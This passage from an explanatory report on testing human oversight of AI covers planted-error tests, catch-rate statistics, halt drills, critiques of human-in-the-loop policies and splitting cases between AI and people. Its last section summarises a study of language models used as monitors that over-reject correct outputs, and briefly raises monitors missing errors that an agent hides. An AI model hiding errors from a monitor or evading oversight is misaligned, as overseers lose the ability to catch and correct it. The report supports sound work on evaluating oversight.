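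A benefits office could adapt the method as follows.

1. *Choose the errors.* Start with outputs that the office has confirmed were wrong. Include some that staff accepted and a later recheck exposed, because the errors staff caught at the time were probably the easier ones. Then ask experts with unlimited time which errors an officer could detect from the file. If they can detect 70 out of 100, and officers catch 60 per cent of those 70, the real catch rate is only 42 per cent.
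2. *Hide them.* Send them through the normal queue, with current dates and at irregular intervals. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when.
3. *Keep them rare.* People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which one output in ten is wrong flatters an overseer who normally sees one in a hundred.
4. *Prevent harm.* Invent a claimant from the details of closed cases, so that no real person can lose money. Block any letter or payment, tell the officer about the test straight after the decision, and keep the case out of the data used to retrain the model. At the end of each day, check that every planted case has left the system.
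5. *Measure three things.* These are the catch rate on planted errors, the wrong-override rate on outputs that someone has confirmed are correct, and the response time.

An average response time leaves out the errors that officers missed, so it makes their performance look better than it is. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors (60 per cent), but catch 6 of those only after the refusal letter would have gone out, they have caught 24 in time, or 48 per cent.

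The office needs the wrong-override rate to tell better judgement from greater suspicion (the d′ and criterion of the section on overrides).

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who approve the actions of software agents. The tester inserts proposals that are wrong but harmless and blocks them before they take effect. Testers can't safely plant errors in a car on a public road, so they need a simulator or a closed track.

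### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The measured rate is 60 per cent, but another 50 errors would probably have given a different figure. A 95 per cent interval shows how far off the measurement could be. One standard formula, Wilson's, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. For 30 out of 50, it gives 46 to 72 per cent.

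If the deployer requires a catch rate of at least 80 per cent, this small test already settles the matter, because the whole interval lies below 80. If it requires 50 per cent, the test leaves the matter open. To show that the true rate exceeds a required level *r*, the deployer needs

*n* > 3.84 × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p* − *r*)²

which comes to 96 planted errors for a measured 60 per cent against a required 50. Even that is optimistic. If the true rate is 60 per cent, a test has only about an even chance of measuring 60 or more. The table shows how many planted errors give the deployer a four-in-five chance of a clear pass.

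| Required catch rate | True catch rate | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 50 |
| 50% | 60% | about 190 |
| 80% | 90% | about 110 |
| 80% | 85% | about 470 |

An office that handles 400 cases a day and plants 4 errors among them each day will take 13 working days to plant 50 errors and almost ten weeks to plant 190. Planting more each day would be faster, but then errors would no longer be rare. Langer and colleagues also point out that a system update or a change of staff may require another test.

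These numbers are for a whole office. If ten officers share 50 planted errors, each sees five, and an officer who catches three of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which used data from 728 screeners at a European airport, suggests that measuring one person with reasonable reliability takes about 100 false threats. It also recommends using a large, representative library of threats and adjusting for how hard each image is. A manager should therefore not discipline anyone over a few misses. Large differences between officers also make the interval for the whole office wider than the formula suggests.

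### What catch rate to require

The law doesn't set a minimum, but one proposal offers a way to work one out. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* that the Act should require tests of human oversight for every high-risk use, but Article 14 as adopted doesn't require them. The simplest test compares what happened under oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Walter argued that if people don't prevent harm, or make it worse, nobody should rely on them as a safeguard.

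With the costs from the section on overrides, the overseer does better than the system alone if

catch rate > (share of outputs correct ÷ share wrong) × wrong-override rate × (C_o ÷ C_m).

The shares of right and wrong outputs must come from the system's real work, because planting errors in the test changes them. In the earlier example, the system is right 95 per cent of the time and officers wrongly override 4 per cent of its correct outputs (38 of 950). If all errors are equally bad, officers must catch 76 per cent of the system's errors, so those who catch 30 of 50 (60 per cent) seem to fail. But the 4 per cent is also an estimate. The true figure could be 3 per cent, which would lower the requirement to 57 per cent, so the test can't show whether these officers improve accuracy. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong override, the requirement falls to about 8 per cent, well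 below the officers' 60 per cent.

Walter's comparison works only where someone can establish the right answer. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so two auditors could score the same override differently. The deployer would have to choose a definition before the test, because otherwise it could pick one afterwards to justify almost any result.

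### Halt drills

Planted errors test how people handle single outputs. The office has to hold drills to find out whether they can stop the whole system. It should announce the first drill and use a test copy, because a badly run drill can interrupt the service for real claimants.

| Drill | What the office does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Timed stop | An officer reports an invented fault | Minutes until someone answers, until someone takes charge and until the last output appears |
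| Staff absent | The same, with the named manager and the usual technician out of reach | Whether the deputy knows that they may act, and has a login that works |
| Fallback service | Staff work without the system for half a day | Cases finished, cases waiting and mistakes |
| Restart | Someone tries to restart the system without the required approval, then with it | Whether the first attempt fails, and whether every held case goes through exactly once |

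The first drill times answering and taking charge separately because a person can pick up the phone in seconds and still need ten minutes to understand the problem. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring both times whenever an agent hands a task to a person, along with what information reaches the person and what the agent does in the meantime. If stopping the system takes 12 minutes in an office that handles 400 cases a day, about 11 more outputs go through, and somebody has to find and hold them.

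The fallback drill is the most likely to disappoint. If only two officers are free and each can review 84 cases a day by hand, 232 of the day's 400 cases are left at the end of the day. After three days the backlog is nearly 700. An office that learns this in a drill can arrange for more staff or decide in advance which claims go first.

The case for halt drills is based more on failures than on experiments. In Knight Capital's failure, for example, staff had no written procedure to follow. Drills also have a limit. In a real incident, nobody knows at first whether there is a fault, and a drill can't reproduce that uncertainty.

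### Warning signs in ordinary records

Between tests, the deployer can look for signs of trouble in records it already keeps. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to check, not proof of neglect.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | Staff accept whatever appears | The system is very accurate, or staff get only easy cases | Have someone decide a random sample again without seeing the output |
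| Reviews that last seconds | Nobody reads the file | The officer read it earlier or in another program, or the case is obvious | Compare with the time a careful colleague needs, and check when the officer opened the documents |
| Identical justifications | Staff paste the same text | The form offers fixed wording, or many cases share one reason | Check whether the stated reason is true of each file |
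| One officer makes most of the overrides | The others have given up checking | That officer gets the difficult cases | Give the others some of the same cases |

Hsu and colleagues would use such signs to check a bank's claim that people approve an agent's important actions. The logs should show reviewers taking time over approvals, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If reviewers consistently accept by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. This removes the advantage of having an approver in name only. But a bank could game the check by telling staff to wait a minute and reject a few proposals a day, which is why the scheme also uses planted errors.

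### Which remedies have evidence behind them

If a test goes badly, the deployer has several remedies to choose from, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The EDPS suggests that, where there is time, overseers record their own judgement before they see the output. The record makes automation bias visible, as it did with the clinicians who assessed ear images, but it is less clear that it prevents the bias. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers also gave their own estimates first, and still grew more confident in its mistakes. Recording a judgement also takes review time that an officer with 63 seconds per case doesn't have.

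A second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's decision, as under the two-person rule for biometric matches. If two independent reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent. But each may still relax because the other is there. If their rates drop to 40 per cent, together they catch only 64 per cent, little more than one careful reviewer would catch alone. The office should therefore plant errors to test the pair as well as each reviewer.

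Training seems to work better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, whereas a 20-hour course did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Feedback on past decisions also helps. Walter describes an online experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which such feedback helped more people notice an algorithm's bias and improved their decisions. An explanation of the algorithm also helped more people notice the bias, but it did not improve their decisions on average. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the system and the people stay the same. Testing people with planted errors also trains them, because it gives them immediate feedback. The catch rate may fall again if the office stops planting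 errors.

EU law requires airport screeners to rotate between tasks. They should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then do other work for at least ten minutes, but the evidence for this exact limit is thin. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from Basel, notes that little is known about how performance changes over such a session. A later experiment, summarised in CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, suggests that officers in a remote screening room can feasibly review images for 30 to 40 minutes if they can stop early when their concentration fades. An office that followed the airport rule would have 280 minutes of review in a 7-hour day, or 42 seconds for each of 400 cases, unless it hired more people.

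Fewer, better-chosen alerts address the well-documented "cry-wolf effect", in which many false alarms can lead operators to ignore alarms altogether (Huegli, 2021, *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*). Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 10 of them genuine, and staff act on 40 per cent of the genuine ones, dealing with 4 problems. If a stricter filter raises 30 alerts, 8 of them genuine, and staff act on 80 per cent of the genuine ones, they deal with about 6. But the stricter filter misses two genuine problems, so the deployer has to keep checking a sample of the cases that raise no alert.

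Practice on known failures with immediate feedback seems the best of these remedies to try first, because it has some experimental support and the office needs the planted errors anyway. None of the remedies works if the workload sum shows that overseers have no time to look at the file.

### The European standard is still a draft

Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Europe has been writing a standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

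The draft covers much of what a deployer would want to test. Its table of contents lists clauses on overload, the time available to react, testing for automation bias, and the transition to a safe state. It also lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and one on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

The final version could arrive quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if its draft gets a positive response. Comments can then be addressed only in the next version, so if the procedure applies to this draft, weaknesses that reviewers found could remain in the first edition. The first standard written to support the AI Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026. The draft of a separate international guide to human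 oversight, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

In the meantime, deployers can use AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, which lists "forced error" among its measures for keeping overseers aware. The finished European standard may still leave deployers with testing to do, because the draft is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits office that buys its model would still have to count its own cases, plant errors and practise stopping the system.

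## What to do where people cannot intervene effectively

A deployer that tests its overseers with planted errors and halt drills may find that they can't do their job, even after more training. Policymakers rarely plan for that result. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that while the EU was drafting the AI Act, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop can't correct a system in every case, but the final recitals omit the warning. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is "quickly becoming the default answer" for AI in government in the United States.

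### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. The argument has three steps:

1. The policies assume that people can catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. People can't do this reliably.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

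The claim about what policies assume fits the AI Act, which is newer than the survey. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an overseer who corrects nothing does little to reduce those risks.

The claim that people can't do the job is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's call screeners and Germany's radiologists caught some errors, although reviewers in several of the experiments described earlier missed most wrong outputs. An officer who is less accurate than the model overall can still correct it in the few cases where a landlord's letter settles the matter. Asking people to correct a system that an agency bought because it outperforms them is therefore less of a contradiction than Green suggests.

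The claim about legitimacy has the least direct evidence. In a 2021 experiment by Naomi Aoki, people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. Courts can find the same assurance persuasive. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing if the scores came with written warnings and did not decide the sentence. Engel and Grgić-Hlača later found in an experiment that such warnings had limited effects. But none of this shows that oversight requirements lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms. Showing that would require comparing agencies that have such a requirement with similar ones that don't.

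Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This would slow down good systems as well as bad ones, and a small town council may not be able to judge the evidence. It would also hold a new algorithm to a standard that the agency's existing procedures may never have met.

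### Who takes the blame

An oversight requirement that people can't meet also puts the overseers at risk of being blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that operators who absorb the blame protect the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The instruments showed the valve as closed, and none measured whether water still covered the core. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false readings, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with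 a clogged pipe.

Certification rules can produce the same result. Under the American rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

Within about a week of the death in Tempe, the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is a weaker example than Three Mile Island, because the operator could have prevented the death by watching the road.

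Blame doesn't always stay with the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests they did so partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Boeing blamed the 737 MAX pilots until investigators found the flaw in MCAS. Elish's examples, which don't include the 737 MAX, illustrate an idea but don't show how often operators take undeserved blame.

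Elish writes about public blame but not about how fear of it changes an overseer's decisions. The override threshold from earlier can show this effect. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the overseer should override when the chance of an error exceeds 9 per cent. But suppose managers punish a wrong override four times as harshly as a missed error, because "I followed the system" is an accepted excuse. An overseer who wants to avoid blame will override only when the chance of an error exceeds 80 per cent. If managers punish only missed errors, the overseer's safest course is to override everything. Neither policy helps an overseer who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

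Liability law could have a similar effect on doctors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's concern that following AI recommendations will become the standard of care. A doctor who departed from a recommendation would then be liable if the patient came to harm, and so would have a reason to follow it even when in doubt. Crootof and her co-authors thought this was still some way off.

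*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it, such as those who design the product. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the human to do. That seems fairer, and it gives providers and deployers a reason to fix their systems. But overseers should still answer for what they control, because otherwise an operator who streams television at work would have less reason to stop.

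### Reasons to keep a person who catches few errors

Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that people in the loop often fail. They trace the problem to a habit of assigning people and machines the work each does better, which dates back to a 1951 list for air traffic control. Regulators who add a flexible human to a consistent machine, expecting the strengths of both, may instead get a slow process in which a biased person overrides good outputs and approves bad ones. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and to decide first what the person is there to do.

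They distinguish nine roles, and one person can hold several. Here is how six of them might look in a benefits office:

| Role | What the officer does | What a test should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Finds wrong flags and overrides them | Catch rate and wrong-override rate |
| Resilience | Keeps claims moving when the model is down | Cases finished in a fallback drill |
| Justification | Gives the claimant reasons for a refusal | Whether the reasons match the file |
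| Dignity | Hears the claimant before refusing | Whether what the claimant said could change the result |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Whether the officer had power over it |
| Friction | Slows down refusals | Whether claimants had time to object |

Human oversight can also serve to preserve jobs. The Social Science Research Council (2026) reports that American unions see human-in-the-loop laws as a vital protection against job losses. Lawmakers with that aim don't need to pretend that the workers catch errors.

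In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give an example of what a person can add besides correcting errors. A teacher sees that a student is doing badly, talks to them and learns that they are looking after siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline, even if an AI marked all the student's work correctly. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act puts such aims only partly into practice.

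So a low catch rate doesn't prove that a person is useless. But it doesn't justify the policies Green criticises, which promise that people will correct the AI's errors. If a hospital tells patients that a doctor checks every AI diagnosis, the doctor's kindness doesn't excuse missed errors. Making a person accountable also requires care. Corrêa and colleagues note that oversight provides a person who can be held liable, since the AI can't be. If that person has no real control, the law has made them the scapegoat Elish warns about.

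### Checks on the overseers

Johann Laux, who also co-wrote the work on automation bias in the AI Act, would keep human oversight but design it on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and divided powers all express distrust of officials, and citizens can trust a government more because those checks exist. Laux applies this both to people who shape a decision before it takes effect and to those who review it later, such as auditors. There are six principles:

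- *Justification.* An agency shows evidence that its overseers are competent.
- *Periodic mandates.* Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- *Collective decisions.* Several people decide together, which makes one person's bias or bad motives matter less.
- *Limited powers.* No single body controls all the oversight.
- *Legal accountability.* People affected by a decision can complain or go to court.
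- *Transparency.* Outsiders can see how the oversight works.

Some of these measures conflict. Laux acknowledges that auditors who rotate away take hard-won knowledge of the system with them. Collective decisions also depend on the voting rule. Laux suggests adding a third person to the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches if the check is meant to pool people's judgement. Suppose each checker catches 60 per cent of false matches and wrongly rejects 4 per cent of true ones, and they err independently.

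| Rule | False matches caught | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, and either can reject | 84% | 7.8% |
| Three checkers, and the majority decides | 65% | 0.5% |

If a false match could lead to an arrest, two checkers with a veto are probably better than a majority of three.

Laux demands evidence much as Green does, and warns that a written justification can suggest certainty where people disagree about what a fair result is. The principles have not been tested as a package, and they can't give an overseer more time or better information.

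### Six alternatives to case-by-case review

The right alternative depends on why people fail. Slowing the system down helps an overseer who has too little time, but not one who has no evidence to check the output against.

| Alternative | What it solves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the system | Nobody has to react in time, because the system can't take the harmful action | The limit may block a necessary action, or stop working in an emergency |
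| Automatic shutdown | Nobody has to notice the fault first | False alarms interrupt the service, and some stops are dangerous |
| Slower or reversible operation | People get time to check, or can undo the result | Everyone waits longer, and some harm is permanent |
| Narrower use | The system handles only cases where it, or its overseers, do well | Staff must sort the cases and handle the rest |
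| Review of patterns | Analysts find faults that no single case reveals | The first people harmed get no protection |
| Not deploying | The system's errors never occur | The errors and costs of the old method remain |

Airbus flight computers have a built-in limit that normally blocks any command that would stall the aircraft. When ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying. Elish stresses that automation has made flying much safer overall. But a deployer that relies on a limit has to plan for the limit failing,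 because its staff will have had little practice without it.

Automatic shutdown needs a similar plan. Perez argues that lawmakers should treat failure in complex AI systems as normal, and calls for fallbacks that don't depend on AI in case the shutdown itself fails. A hospital, for example, could keep enough radiologists to read urgent scans without the tool.

Even when a system runs more slowly or its decisions are made reversible, people can still get something while they wait. A benefits office could pay a flagged claimant part of the advance at once and the rest after a check. This would give an honest claimant some money for food and reduce the loss if the claim is dishonest. If officers check rent claims well but self-employed income poorly, the office could also use the model only for rent claims.

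Reviewing patterns across many cases can reveal problems that individual officers can't see. Suppose a model wrongly flags 8 per cent of honest claimants under 25 and 5 per cent of older ones. With 2,000 honest claims from each group, an analyst would find about 160 wrong flags in the younger group and 100 in the older one, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The office can then fix the model, but some of the 160 may already have gone without money. It should reopen their cases, and it still needs a way for claimants to object before an analyst notices the pattern.

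It makes sense not to deploy an AI system when the system and its overseers together do more harm than the existing method. The existing method may also be poor. Crootof and colleagues, for example, cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost. A government may also decide to ban some uses outright where the main objection is something other than accuracy.

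### Splitting cases between AI and people

A deployer can also let the AI decide some cases alone and send the others to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to divide the cases and tests the answer online with people who judged whether factual statements were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

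If the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, following the AI is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people were right when they saw the same figure, and called this V(*x*). To maximise accuracy, the AI should decide a case alone when

the larger of *x* and 1 − *x* > V(*x*).

For example, suppose the AI is 95 per cent sure that a statement is true, and people who see that figure are right 88 per cent of the time. The AI should decide. If it is only 60 per cent sure and people are right 70 per cent of the time, a person should decide. (These figures are invented.)

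In the experiment, people did worse than the AI alone when it was confident. They gave its assessment too little weight and put in less effort. When the AI was uncertain, people did better than it did. The best arrangement therefore automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's assessment.

However, showing people the assessment in those uncertain cases added almost nothing, and nearly all the gain came from choosing who decides. The researchers had used a first round of data to predict the accuracy of five arrangements. When they tested all five on people, each result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction.

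If the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case, AI advice becomes more valuable. People who saw the AI's assessment for every statement did significantly better than people who saw none. Showing the assessment as one of three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as showing the exact figure.

People underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence, not because they distrusted the AI. The radiologists described earlier had instead given the AI's evidence too little weight. Advice to "trust the AI more" may therefore address the radiologists' problem but not overconfidence in one's own evidence.

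The case for splitting decisions between people and AI also changes as models improve. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They based this estimate on the earlier data on people, not a new experiment.

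These were untrained people checking statements, and both kinds of error counted equally. A specialist with a patient's chart could add more, and a benefits office might want a person to review every refusal because wrongful refusals do so much harm. The method also needs an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and GPT-5-mini's confidence hardly separated them in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

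Splitting also means that nobody catches the mistakes the AI makes confidently. The deployer should therefore have people decide a random sample of the automated cases again, and stop automating them if errors are much more common than expected.

### AI systems as monitors

If people can't keep up, another AI system could check the outputs. It doesn't get tired, and a deployer can test it on thousands of planted errors. But like a person, it can flag too many correct outputs or miss too many errors.

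In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as monitors. In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as price and good service. The monitor saw customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the restaurant failed one criterion, and the monitor always saw a review that revealed this. The researchers also varied the account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, from no account to a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have verified the criterion the restaurant failed.

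More detailed accounts made the monitors more likely to reject correct recommendations. The most affected model wrongly rejected 58 per cent of them with no account and 96 per cent with the most detailed one. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrong rejection by about 44 per cent. The monitors caught nearly all errors in both conditions, 99.3 per cent with no account and 100 per cent with the most detailed one. In signal detection terms, their criterion moved towards rejection.

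Part of the problem was that the monitors couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced wrong rejections, but those that remained still increased with the level of detail. Most of the effect came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, while results for the two Anthropic models barely changed.

A monitor can defeat its purpose by rejecting correct outputs. If a system gets 950 of 1,000 outputs right and the monitor rejects 58 per cent of those 950, people have to review 551 correct outputs as well as the real errors. At 96 per cent, they have to review 912, so the monitor saves them almost no work. A deployer that tested only whether the monitor caught errors would miss this problem.

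The errors in this experiment were also visible in the evidence, so the near-perfect catch rates don't show that a monitor would find errors that the evidence doesn't reveal or that an agent was hiding. Outside testers have found gaps in such monitoring. People who review only the outputs a monitor rejects will never see the ones it wrongly accepts, so they also need to review a random sample of accepted outputs.
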